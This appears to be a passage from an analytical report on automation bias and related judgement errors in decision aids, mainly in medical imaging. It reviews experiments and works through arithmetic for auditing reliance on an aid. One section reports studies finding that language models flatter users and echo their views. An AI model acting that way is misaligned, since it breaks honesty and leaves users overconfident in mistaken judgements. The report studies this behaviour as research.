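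If the 1992 paper reports on the same twelve crews, and the researchers divided them equally, four crews used each checklist. The famous result would then be three crews out of four against one out of four. If the type of checklist made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear by chance nearly half the time. The result would justify further experiments, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

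The design is still useful because the two electronic checklists separate the effect of a screen from the effect of leaving out a step. Requiring a crew to acknowledge each item gives them a chance to check it. If crews made more errors when the software marked off the items, the missing step would be a plausible cause. A human assistant who ticked off the items on a paper list and handed it to the captain would remove the same step.

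A later trial, described in Aviation Today, provides better evidence that pilots can act on a prompt against their own standards. Pilots on simulated flights received a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their decision is therefore hard to defend as a reasonable judgement of the risk, although they answered the questionnaire without an alarm in front of them.

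The pilots either did not look at the other indicators or looked but gave them too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios, about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power station. In each one, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and students learned how reliable each was before choosing which to follow. In the aircraft scenario, 70 students had to shut down one of two engines. They usually followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer.

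Skitka's conclusion that people commit these errors because they fail to look at other evidence, and not because they discount it, goes somewhat too far. A student who reads the reliability of both sources in one sentence is in a very different position from a pilot who hears an alarm. The average in the aircraft scenario also hides two groups, one that tended to follow the computer and one that tended to follow the gauges. But the scenarios show that most people don't favour a computer when the competing evidence is equally easy to see.

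The other two scenarios revealed a preference for taking action. In one version of the nuclear scenario, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown; in the other, the gauges indicated that one was needed. Skitka's averages imply that students followed the computer in 68% of choices when it recommended the shutdown, but in only 31% when the gauges indicated one. They therefore chose the shutdown about two times in three in both versions. Since an aid's alerts usually recommend an action, some commission errors that look like deference to a machine may come from this preference. It would presumably also make students more likely to follow a colleague who urged a shutdown.

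None of these studies had a person give the same false alarm. Machines typically add a prompt that arrives before the evidence and is easier to notice. Skitka describes automated aids as psychologically "loud". A co-pilot could give an equally noticeable warning by shouting, but the captain could ask him what he had seen.

### Steady reliability and complacency

A good aid is most likely to cause errors through complacency, the slack monitoring that can develop when a machine does a task. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A system with constant reliability has no periods of worse performance that might remind its user to check it.

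Researchers long thought that automation bias occurred mainly when people did several tasks at once, as pilots do. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found it in people with only one task, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. Its examples include looking for cancer on scans and interpreting heart tracings with a computer's help. Hospitals therefore can't rely on removing distractions and other tasks to prevent the bias.

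Another review, by Parasuraman and Manzey in 2010, attributes both complacency and automation bias to too much trust that a system is working properly. They found that automation bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis, and when it doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case. A colleague could also recommend a biopsy without saying how sure he was, but the reader could ask him.

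Overtrust cannot simply mean overestimating how often the machine is right. Students in Skitka's first experiment thought that the monitor announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. By their own estimate they could expect it to miss nearly one event in five, and they still left much of the watching to it. (They gave this estimate after the flights, so they may have thought better of the monitor while using it.)

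In Skitka's report, students who estimated that the monitor gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44) and missed fewer unannounced events (−0.35). These students evidently thought the monitor less reliable, so the result fits the ordinary view that distrust makes people check. The cause could also run the other way, since students who checked the gauges would have discovered more of the monitor's mistakes. The report describes the students who thought the monitor most reliable as the least likely to make errors, which is puzzling because the correlations seem to show the opposite.

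A more recent experiment shows reliance growing within a single session. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people classify 60 images with a fictitious AI that was wrong on ten of them. People followed more of its last five errors than its first five. Vicente and Matute suggest this could be due to fatigue, habit or growing trust. Fatigue alone is unlikely to explain it, because people who did the same task without the AI made few errors throughout.

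People can sensibly check a good aid somewhat less carefully, so improving an aid can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose an aid is wrong on 5% of scans, and readers who know this check carefully enough to catch 80% of its errors. Then 1% of all scans end in an uncaught error. If the hospital buys a better aid that is wrong on only 2% of scans, and the readers relax and catch only 30% of its errors, uncaught errors rise to 1.4% of scans. Uncaught errors will still fall if the improvement in the aid outweighs the loss of vigilance, so a hospital has to measure both the aid's error rate and the share of errors its readers catch.

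Even a reader whose attention never slips will catch a smaller share of a better aid's errors. Suppose she is 95% sure that a scan is harmless, but the aid recommends a biopsy. If the aid is 85% accurate, it is right in 23% of such disagreements, so she should keep her own answer if all that matters is getting the diagnosis right. If it is 99% accurate, it is right in 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95% of cases while she is right in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%, so the aid is right in 84% of their disagreements. She should now follow it, and although she will then miss errors she would have caught with the worse aid, she will miss them because of justified reliance rather than bias.

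The same arithmetic applies to a colleague who is right 99% of the time, but his accuracy and the aid's differ in how much they vary and how visibly. A reader can see that a colleague is tired or has been interrupted, and can check his work more closely that day. The aid may be much less accurate on images from an old scanner, but its recommendations look the same.

People may also start with higher expectations of a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues claim that people tend to regard automated systems as highly capable, and cite an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which participants predicted how such a system would perform relative to a human assistant. Expectations that people hold before using the aid belong to the label effect. To isolate the effect of steady performance, researchers would need to give people a human adviser with the same unbroken record over the same number of cases,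 and none of these studies did so.

People can also defer to a machine that lacks a good record. In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Complacency from long reliable service explains this poorly. Time pressure or doubts about their authority to overrule the system might explain it better.

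### The same error in many cases and many people

Doctors who share an aid also share its errors. Suppose ten doctors at a hospital each see 20 patients a year with an unusual but harmless pattern, and each doctor has a 10% chance of always misreading it. On average, one doctor will misread it, and 20 patients will get a needless biopsy. If all ten doctors instead follow an aid with the same 10% chance of always misreading the pattern, the average is still 20 patients, but either all 200 will get a needless biopsy or none will.

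Second opinions also become less useful when both doctors follow the same aid, because the second will repeat the first one's mistake. Among the ten doctors working alone, a patient who asks for another opinion has a 90% chance of getting a doctor who reads the pattern correctly. The nearest human parallel is a department where everyone learned the same wrong rule from one respected teacher.

Vicente and Matute tested whether people keep making an aid's errors after the aid is removed. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in squares presented as tissue samples. The AI aid was right about every kind of sample except those with a 40 to 60 colour split, which it always got wrong.

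The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, only established that the AI misled people. Those with its advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples on which it was wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without. In the next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, participants also worked through a second set of samples under different conditions. The table shows the share of 40/60 samples they misclassified:

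| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: aid, then no aid | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no aid in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: aid, then no aid | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no aid, then aid | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its characteristic error after the researchers switched it off. Vicente and Matute had expected that working alone first would protect people, but the last row shows that people who had got 93% of these samples right by themselves followed the AI's wrong advice as often as anyone.

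In the second experiment, 58% of participants with the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and 81% of participants said so in the third. This makes their own errors hard to justify. Unaided people were right on about 94% of the 40/60 samples, and the AI was right on 83% of all samples in the second experiment. Someone who had looked properly at a 40/60 sample and knew both figures should have expected the AI to be right in only about 24% of the cases where they disagreed.

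The researchers offer two explanations for the carry-over. People may need time to start paying attention again after leaving the work to the AI, or they may have learnt a new rule from it. To test for a new rule, the researchers included five samples that were exactly half dark and half light, which participants saw only when working without the AI. People who had already used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of its error in the second experiment and 74% in the third, compared with 43% and 53% for people who had not yet used it. If people were only slow to regain their attention, their answers would not lean in one direction on samples with no correct answer, so at least some participants seem to have learnt a rule.

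A human teacher who mislabelled the same samples would probably pass on the mistake too, since people learn most classifications from other people. Vicente and Matute had no group with a human adviser, so their experiments show that people can inherit an AI's bias, but not whether they inherit it more readily than a person's.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) report experiments with 1,401 participants, whose biases grew more after interacting with a biased AI than after interacting with other people. They also varied whether participants believed they were dealing with a machine or a person. They attribute AI's greater effect to its tendency to exaggerate the bias in the human judgements it learnt from, and to people perceiving AI differently from other people.

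The first cause is a property of the answers, so a person who gave equally exaggerated answers might have a similar influence. Machines typically add the exaggeration, because a system that learns from thousands of slightly biased judgements can improve its score by predicting the more common answer more often than people gave it. The second cause is a label effect, which can combine with the first.

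People can also lose a skill through lack of practice without inheriting any particular error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a study of doctors who used AI to look for abnormalities during colonoscopies. After extensive use, their rate of detecting adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI fell from 28% to 22%. This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth, in how often doctors found a growth, though van Zyl calls it a 6% decline in accuracy. The drop could also reflect changes in the patients or the workload over time.

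A surgeon who let a colleague do all the difficult operations would also get out of practice. But a colleague goes on holiday and has his own patients, so the surgeon would still have to do some of them, whereas software can take over part of every case for years.

### Fluent answers from language models

Older aids gave a beep or a score, while a language model can write a confident paragraph of reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial to measure how far physicians over-rely on ChatGPT-4o. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examines whether physicians' diagnoses are worse when the model's recommendations are wrong than when they are error-free. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model.

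Van Zyl reports on what is probably the same trial, in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading language model was wrong. Random assignment strengthens the design, and physicians could ignore the model, which makes the trial more like ordinary practice. But it compares wrong advice with error-free advice, so it has the same limits as the mammography experiment.

The study also cannot show that fluency caused the errors, because physicians in both groups read text from a language model. To test fluency, researchers would have to give one group a wrong diagnosis as a bare label and another group the same diagnosis with a polished explanation. They could then repeat the test with both versions attributed to a doctor. If the explanation misled people equally whether it was attributed to a doctor or a model, the effect would come from how the advice was delivered, and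 an eloquent colleague could also cause it.

Other experiments suggest that people respond to the quality of writing regardless of who wrote it, as they did to the planner's measured style in Kapadia and colleagues' study of financial advice. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments on influence and manipulation, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. On this evidence, a language model has no special ability to persuade readers. But it can very easily write a fluent case for every wrong answer, whereas a colleague who is guessing will often hesitate or give a very short answer.

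### Answers that agree with the user

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The resulting error is the reverse of the usual commission error, because the user keeps her own wrong opinion instead of adopting the machine's. If a reader types "this looks harmless to me, do you agree?" and the model answers that her reasoning is sound, she may take its answer as an independent opinion even though it only repeats hers.

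How strongly a model's agreement supports a reader's view depends on how often the model would have disagreed. If the reader is right 75% of the time and the model, judging independently, is right 85% of the time, their agreement raises the chance that she is right to 94%. If the model always repeats her view, the chance stays at 75%. If it repeats her view half of the time and judges independently the other half, agreement raises the chance to only 83%. A reader who doesn't know that the model repeats her view will be much too confident, even if she reasons perfectly from what she has heard about its accuracy.

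In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

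The count of endorsements shows that flattery is more typical of these models than of people, at least for questions about personal conduct. The experiments show that it changes people's judgements, but a conflict with a friend differs from a medical scan, where the patient's diagnosis can eventually prove the flatterer wrong. A junior doctor who agrees with everything a consultant proposes could make her just as overconfident as a flattering model could, but she probably knows that he wants a good reference and can discount his agreement. A user may see no such motive in software, and so take its agreement at face value.

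## Errors that occur with any adviser or with none

Psychologists demonstrated many errors of judgement long before hospitals had decision aids. People still make these errors when they work with software, and an auditor who first notices them in that setting may blame the software for all of them.

### Numbers that carry no information

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched the researchers spin a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which, as Collins explains, they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

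People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards, so those who started with the small numbers guessed lower. Someone reading a scan can likewise anchor on their own first impression.

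Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust too little. A rival explanation, *selective accessibility*, is that the number brings to mind information that fits it. The reader who still has the previous patient's risk of 70% on her screen may start from 70% and stop adjusting too soon, or the high figure may make her notice whatever looks suspicious in the new scan. Her estimate alone cannot show which happened.

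The payment result counts against the idea that people stop adjusting out of laziness, because paying them should then have made them adjust further. But they may not have known how far to adjust, or even in which direction. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, describe a theory by Simmons and others that combines the two explanations. It holds that people adjust an estimate further when they are sure whether the true value is higher or lower.

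Anchoring replicates well. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Two did not replicate at all, while anchoring was among the largest effects and was stronger than in the original 1995 study. Participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, then estimated a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. The numbers did not come from a wheel, so some participants may have taken them as hints.

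That possibility matters for decision aids because starting from an informative number is often sensible. Collins gives the example of someone bidding for a four-bedroom house who starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. The previous patient's 70% should not influence the reader's estimate, but a 70% that the aid calculates for the present patient should influence it considerably.

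### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and others tried to measure anchoring on an aid by having 28 pathology experts estimate percentages of tumour cells, first alone and later with AI. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. In each round, the experts judged 20 images, half of them under a ten-second countdown, with the image blurring as time ran out.

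Experts changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one in 38 of the 560 consultations, or about 7%, and the researchers call this share the rate of automation bias. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level required for a common DNA test. An expert who said 24% in the first round and 26% in the second could therefore count as having reversed her judgement.

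The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with the countdown. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the round with the AI always came second and used the same images.

To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The weights were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's figure. In their analysis, the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234. If the two were about equally accurate and made independent errors, each should have had a weight of about half, so the experts gave the AI slightly too little weight.

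The 0.44 is also a doubtful measure of the AI's influence. The experts and the AI judged the same images, so their figures would have risen and fallen together even if the experts had ignored the AI. If 60% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI will probably give a figure near 60%, and so will an expert who looks again after two weeks.

Suppose an expert never looks at the AI's figure, and that figure and her two estimates are all equally accurate, with independent errors. If the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across the images and the errors have a standard deviation of 15, the model will still give the AI a weight of 0.42. Real experts tend to repeat their own errors, so the weight would be lower than this if they ignored the AI. The AI therefore probably had some influence, but the experiment cannot show how much without a group that made both rounds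 of estimates alone.

The researchers' other measure, which ignores the direction of movement, has the same problem. The experts scored 0.51 on average, and in the same invented case an expert who never looked at the AI would score 0.50.

The researchers also split the cases by whether the AI's estimate or the expert's first estimate was closer to the truth. The AI's weight was 0.74 where the AI was closer and 0.30 where it was further away. They take the 0.30 as evidence that experts could not fully disregard poor advice, but an expert who doesn't know which estimate is worse should give both some weight. The difference between the two weights also doesn't prove that the experts could recognise good advice, because an expert whose first estimate was the worse one would tend to move closer to the AI's just by looking at the image again.

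### Time pressure

With the countdown, the AI's weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring, but people should give more weight to advice when their own judgement becomes less reliable. The experts' unaided errors were about 13% larger under the countdown. If the AI was as accurate as an expert without a countdown, and their errors were independent, the best weight for the AI would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. On those assumptions, the experts' increase of 7 points was close to the 6 points that would be justified. A hurried expert should also give more weight to a colleague who has had time to look properly.

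*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. When experts changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one, their final figure was off by an average of 27.8 points with a countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition, and the errors varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

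Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. The same paper cites one in which people relied more on an automated aid when time was short, and another in which they relied on it less. In the student-performance experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people disagreed with wrong AI predictions less often when they had less time. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a busy department relies on its aid too much, particularly if the aid is more accurate than tired staff.

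### Giving advice too little weight

In a *judge-adviser* experiment, a participant called the judge makes an estimate, sees another person's estimate, and then makes a final one. According to Lee and colleagues, people typically move 30% to 35% of the way towards the advice. Psychologists call this *advice discounting*, because people would usually be more accurate if they moved further.

One explanation for why people discount advice is egocentric bias, a preference for their own judgement, sometimes even when they recognise that another is better. Another is that they anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little towards the advice. A third is that they pay more attention to information that fits the view they already hold. Some discounting may be sensible, because people know the reasons for their own estimate but often not the adviser's.

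Advice discounting, giving too little weight to advice from any source, can look like algorithm aversion. Suppose a clinician estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 40%, the aid's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 46%. If the aid is more accurate than she is, an auditor might conclude that she distrusts machines. But if she would also have settled on 46% after seeing a colleague's estimate of 60%, the source made no difference, and replacing the aid with an equally accurate colleague would not help her.

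*Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that people may adopt an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's, because its experts seemed to move about halfway towards the AI, more than the usual 30%. It also cites a study in which general practitioners gave an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. But the 30% comes from other tasks and other people, and Bailey and colleagues found that people move further when the adviser is described in a way that suggests high quality. To show that the experts favoured the AI, a study would have to compare how they respond to the same advice when it is attributed to an AI and when it is attributed to a person.

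People who choose to use an algorithm may still override it too often. Collins reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and others, in which people were more likely to choose a forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts. Among those who chose the model, people who could make only limited adjustments did about as well as the model alone, but those who could change ten of its forecasts did worse. All of them had chosen the algorithm, so a general dislike of algorithms probably does not explain their errors. They more likely overestimated the value of their own corrections, and might have done the same with a colleague's forecasts.

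Lee and colleagues studied how discounting depends on the gap between a person's estimate and the advice. They had participants from South Korean universities rate the creditworthiness of companies, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. When the AI's figure was far from their own, participants were more likely to revise their estimate, but their final answer stayed relatively close to their first one. They therefore discounted the advice most when it could have corrected them most. Discounting distant advice may have been a mistake in this experiment, but at work, a figure far from one's own can also be a sign that the software has failed.

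### Favouring what one already believes

Doctors can show confirmation bias without any adviser. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Mendel and others in which 13% of psychiatrists mainly looked for information that would support their first diagnosis. Those psychiatrists were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

People can also see support for a belief in data that contradict it. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Chapman and Chapman in which people with no clinical training saw diagnoses of imaginary patients with drawings the patients had supposedly made. The participants greatly overestimated how often paranoid patients had drawn peculiar eyes, and they kept believing in the link even when the data showed the opposite pattern. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to how easily the two ideas come to mind together.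 Readers may form similar beliefs about an aid, such as that it always fails on a certain type of scan, so the hospital should check these beliefs against its records.

An adviser can make confirmation bias worse by agreeing with a mistake, which researchers call *false confirmation*. Rosbach et al. point out that a human colleague can do this by endorsing a wrong diagnosis. They also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. When the AI agreed with a wrong first judgement, almost no doctor changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study. But the doctors had made these errors before they saw the AI's advice, so its agreement did harm only if they would otherwise have corrected themselves.

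Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation among pathologists. The number of experts, their years of experience and the images all match those in *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the two papers apparently report the same experiment. The researchers concentrated on cases where the expert's first estimate and final estimate were both wrong. They compared cases where the AI's figure was close to the first estimate and wrong in the same direction with cases where it was more than 15 points away:

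| AI's figure | Weight of the expert's first estimate | Weight of the AI's figure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points, wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 | 78 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 139 |

One paper concludes that experts gave the AI more weight when it confirmed their mistake, but part of the difference may come from how the paper selected cases. It counted a case as confirming the mistake only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the expert's initial estimate and the AI's. This excluded experts who had escaped the shared error. The comparison cases had no such restriction.

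The difference would also matter little in practice. If an expert first estimates 40% and the AI's figure is 50%, a weight of 0.60 moves her estimate by 6 points and a weight of 0.43 moves it by 4.3. The models also share the weakness that an expert's estimate after a second look at an image would partly match the AI's figure even if she ignored it.

The experts were more confident when the AI's figure was close to their own, with an average rating of 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. They could not have known that they and the AI were both wrong. Their extra confidence would be a bias if they knew that the AI tended to make the same mistakes they did and ignored this. Across all the images, average confidence rose from 3.30 without the AI to 3.64 with it, but accuracy also improved. The ratings were not probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the experts became overconfident.

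Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but report that it seemed to weaken it. They measured how far people's final estimates were from the AI's figure as the gap between that figure and their first estimates grew. This measure falls whenever people give the AI more weight, whether or not it agrees with them. The result may therefore be the same increase in reliance that *Stuck on Suggestions* found.

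### Ignoring how rare something is

Another general error, *base-rate neglect*, is judging how likely something is without considering how common it is. Tversky and Kahneman report that even people with extensive training in statistics do this when they judge intuitively.

With a decision aid, base-rate neglect can look like excessive trust. Suppose 10% of patients have a tumour and the aid is right on 85% of scans, for sick and healthy patients alike. Among 1,000 patients, the aid will correctly recommend a biopsy for 85 and wrongly recommend one for 135. A patient for whom it recommends a biopsy therefore has a 39% chance of having a tumour, before anyone looks at the scan. A reader who assumes that the chance is 85% seems to be trusting the aid too much, although her belief about its accuracy is correct. She would make the same mistake with an equally accurate blood test or colleague.

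*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examines base-rate neglect together with *class imbalance*, which occurs when an AI learns from data in which one outcome is much rarer than another. The paper uses the term "compound human-AI bias" rather than saying that one bias amplifies the other, because the two can interact in other ways. For example, an aid that misses many rare tumours might partly offset a doctor's tendency to overestimate how common they are. Correcting only the aid could then lead to more unnecessary biopsies.

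### Seeing the suggestion first or last

The order in which people see the same information can change their judgement. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number either before or after some background information, and then made an estimate. On average, the distance between the estimate and the number was 51% of the distance between the number and the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came last. People therefore stayed closer to the number when they saw it first, which is the opposite of what would happen if they favoured the most recent information.

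The direction of this result is clear, but its size is less certain, because the researchers report a standardised difference of 0.52, while the difference calculated from their averages and standard deviations is about 0.8.

When a reader uses an aid, her anchor is whichever estimate comes first, her own or the aid's. Suppose the scan alone would lead her to estimate a 40% risk, the aid estimates 60%, and she always moves 30% of the way from her anchor towards the other figure. If she forms her own view first, she ends at 46%. If she sees the aid's figure first, she ends at 54%. If she and the aid are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is 50%, so she is off by 4 points either way. An auditor might call the 46% algorithm aversion and the 54% automation bias, although anchoring causes both. A colleague who gave his opinion before she looked at the scan could have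 the same effect as the aid.

Seeing advice early may also change how much evidence a person requires before deciding. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared two kinds of aid in an online experiment with 290 people. A *recommendation-driven* aid proposes an answer, while a *hypothesis-driven* aid helps the user weigh the evidence for possible answers. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendation-driven aid led them to require less evidence, which changed the kinds of error they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

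Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before they say "yes". Suppose 50 of 100 patients have a tumour. One reader misses 10 tumours and orders 10 needless biopsies, and another misses 4 and orders 16. Both are right 80% of the time, so a hospital that recorded only accuracy would not notice that the second reader needs less evidence to order a biopsy. If missing a tumour is much worse than a needless biopsy, the second reader's lower threshold is an improvement.

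Benk and Miller compared two software designs, so their study does not show whether recommendations from a person would have lowered the threshold too. It also doesn't separate the effects of the advice's timing and its form. An experiment on timing alone would have to show the same recommendation to some people before they looked at the case and to others afterwards.

Order also matters across a series of cases. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a study by Nourani and others in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. An early run of successes is evidence that an adviser is good, so some of the extra reliance may be justified. But people who eventually see the same successes and failures should reach the same opinion whatever the order, unless they have reason to think the adviser has changed. People may be just as slow to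 trust a new colleague who makes his worst mistake in his first week.

Working alone on earlier cases does not replace judging each new case before seeing advice. Vicente and Matute's participants had practised the task alone, but they saw the AI's advice on each new sample before forming their own view, and the practice did not protect them.

### When an aid reduces a general error

An aid that causes some errors can correct others. In their second experiment, Lee and colleagues showed participants each company's credit score from the previous year along with the AI's advice, and participants relied less on their own first estimates. The researchers also found that people's accuracy depended on how much effort they made to correct those estimates. Extra information from any source might have helped in the same way, but software can supply it for every case.

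A second opinion from software can also make judgements more consistent. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study in which pathologists looked for dividing cells with an AI as a second rater. With its help, the pathologists agreed with one another more often and performed better than they had alone. The better performance matters because people who all copied the same wrong answer would also agree more.

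An aid might also offset some of the harm done by haste. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the countdown increased the experts' average error by 1.7 points without the AI and by 0.5 points with it. This difference could be due to chance, however. So could the smaller ethnic bias that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found when a teacher's score came from an algorithm.

### Signs that an error is general

If readers make the same error with human advice, the error can occur without a machine. The best evidence is a source comparison, but a hospital may also have records of second opinions from before it bought the aid. If readers used to move about a third of the way towards a colleague's estimate, and now move a third of the way towards an equally accurate aid, the aid has not made them averse to advice. If they move further towards the aid, the hospital still has to check whether the aid is more accurate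 than the colleague before attributing the difference to the label.

The hospital can test for anchoring by adding a group that sees random numbers to its source comparison. If the random numbers affect people's judgements, that suggests anchoring. The size of the effect doesn't show how much of the aid's influence is anchoring, because people may use a figure about the patient differently from a random one.

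An error that readers made before the hospital introduced the aid can occur without it. If readers missed 12% of small tumours before and still miss 12%, the aid may have changed nothing, or it may have helped them find some tumours they used to miss while leading them to miss others. The hospital should therefore check whether they miss the same kinds of tumour as before, not only whether the percentage is the same.

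## Detecting each kind of error in daily work

Few hospitals can run a full source comparison, but any hospital can record how its readers use the aid. For each case, it should log the reader's first judgement, the aid's advice, the evidence the reader opened, the reader's final decision and, when it can be established, the correct answer.

The reader's first judgement, made before seeing the advice, shows whether the advice changed anything. The record of it should include how sure the reader was, because whether it was justified to rely on the advice depends on that. The entry for the advice has to distinguish "no biopsy" from "no result", since the software may have failed to process the scan. A biopsy gives an answer within days, but it may take years to learn whether a patient sent home had a tumour.

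### How recording a first judgement changes behaviour

Asking for a first judgement changes the behaviour the hospital wants to measure. If readers normally see the aid's list before they open a scan, they now have to look at every scan unaided, which may prevent some of the omission errors the audit is meant to count. They may also anchor on their own answer and follow the aid less. Readers in a hurry may enter an arbitrary judgement just to reach the next screen.

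To measure how much recording a first judgement changes final decisions, the hospital can ask for one in a random half of cases and compare the final decisions in the two halves. If readers miss 8% of tumours when they record a first judgement and 12% when they don't, the log understates how many they miss in ordinary work.

*Stuck on Suggestions* recorded first judgements in an earlier session. Doing the same in daily work would not disturb the second reading, but some answers would change between sessions even without advice.

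### Counting the disagreements

Imagine a log of 1,000 cases in which the aid contradicted the reader's first judgement 200 times:

| | Aid right, reader wrong | Aid wrong, reader right | All conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reader switched to the aid's answer | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Reader kept her own answer | 60 | 68 | 128 |

Readers gave up a right answer for wrong advice 12 times. An auditor can report this in at least four ways:

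| The 12 errors as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the reader was right (80) | 15% |
| Cases in which the reader switched (72) | 17% |
| All conflicts (200) | 6% |
| All cases (1,000) | 1.2% |

The 15% measures how readers respond to wrong advice, and the 1.2% measures how often patients are affected. The two can move in opposite directions. If a better aid wrongly contradicted readers only 20 times and they followed it in 10 of those cases, the 1.2% would fall to 1%, but the 15% would rise to 50%.

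The 7% rate of automation bias in *Stuck on Suggestions* is a share of all estimates made with the AI. The same errors make up 57% of the cases in which the pathologists switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Neither figure measures how often the pathologists resisted wrong advice, because neither compares the correct estimates they abandoned with the correct estimates they kept when the AI was wrong. The West Point error rates were hard to interpret for a similar reason.

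The log also shows whether using the aid helped. Readers switched 72 times, gaining 60 right answers and losing 12, a net gain of 48 over never switching. Following the aid in every conflict would have gained 120 and lost 80, a net gain of 40. Switching in 72 conflicts picked at random would have produced a net gain of only about 14, so most of the benefit came from choosing well when to switch.

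Readers also kept their own answer in 128 conflicts with the aid, and the aid was right in 60 of them (47%). If the two kinds of error are equally bad, readers were right on average to keep their answers, so these 60 errors don't by themselves show algorithm aversion.

That average can hide a mistake, so the hospital should divide the conflicts by the reader's confidence and by whether the aid recommended a biopsy. For example, if readers felt unsure in 40 of the 128 and the aid was right in 30 of those, they should have switched in all 40, which would have gained another 20 right answers. Their failure to switch was a bias only if they had some way of knowing how good the aid was.

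### Comparing the aid with colleagues

These counts don't show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. To find out, the hospital needs the same table for second opinions from colleagues. Suppose colleagues contradicted readers 150 times. In the 90 cases where the colleague was right, readers switched 45 times, and in the 60 where the colleague was wrong, they switched 9 times. Readers would then have followed right advice half the time and wrong advice 15% of the time, the same rates as with the aid.

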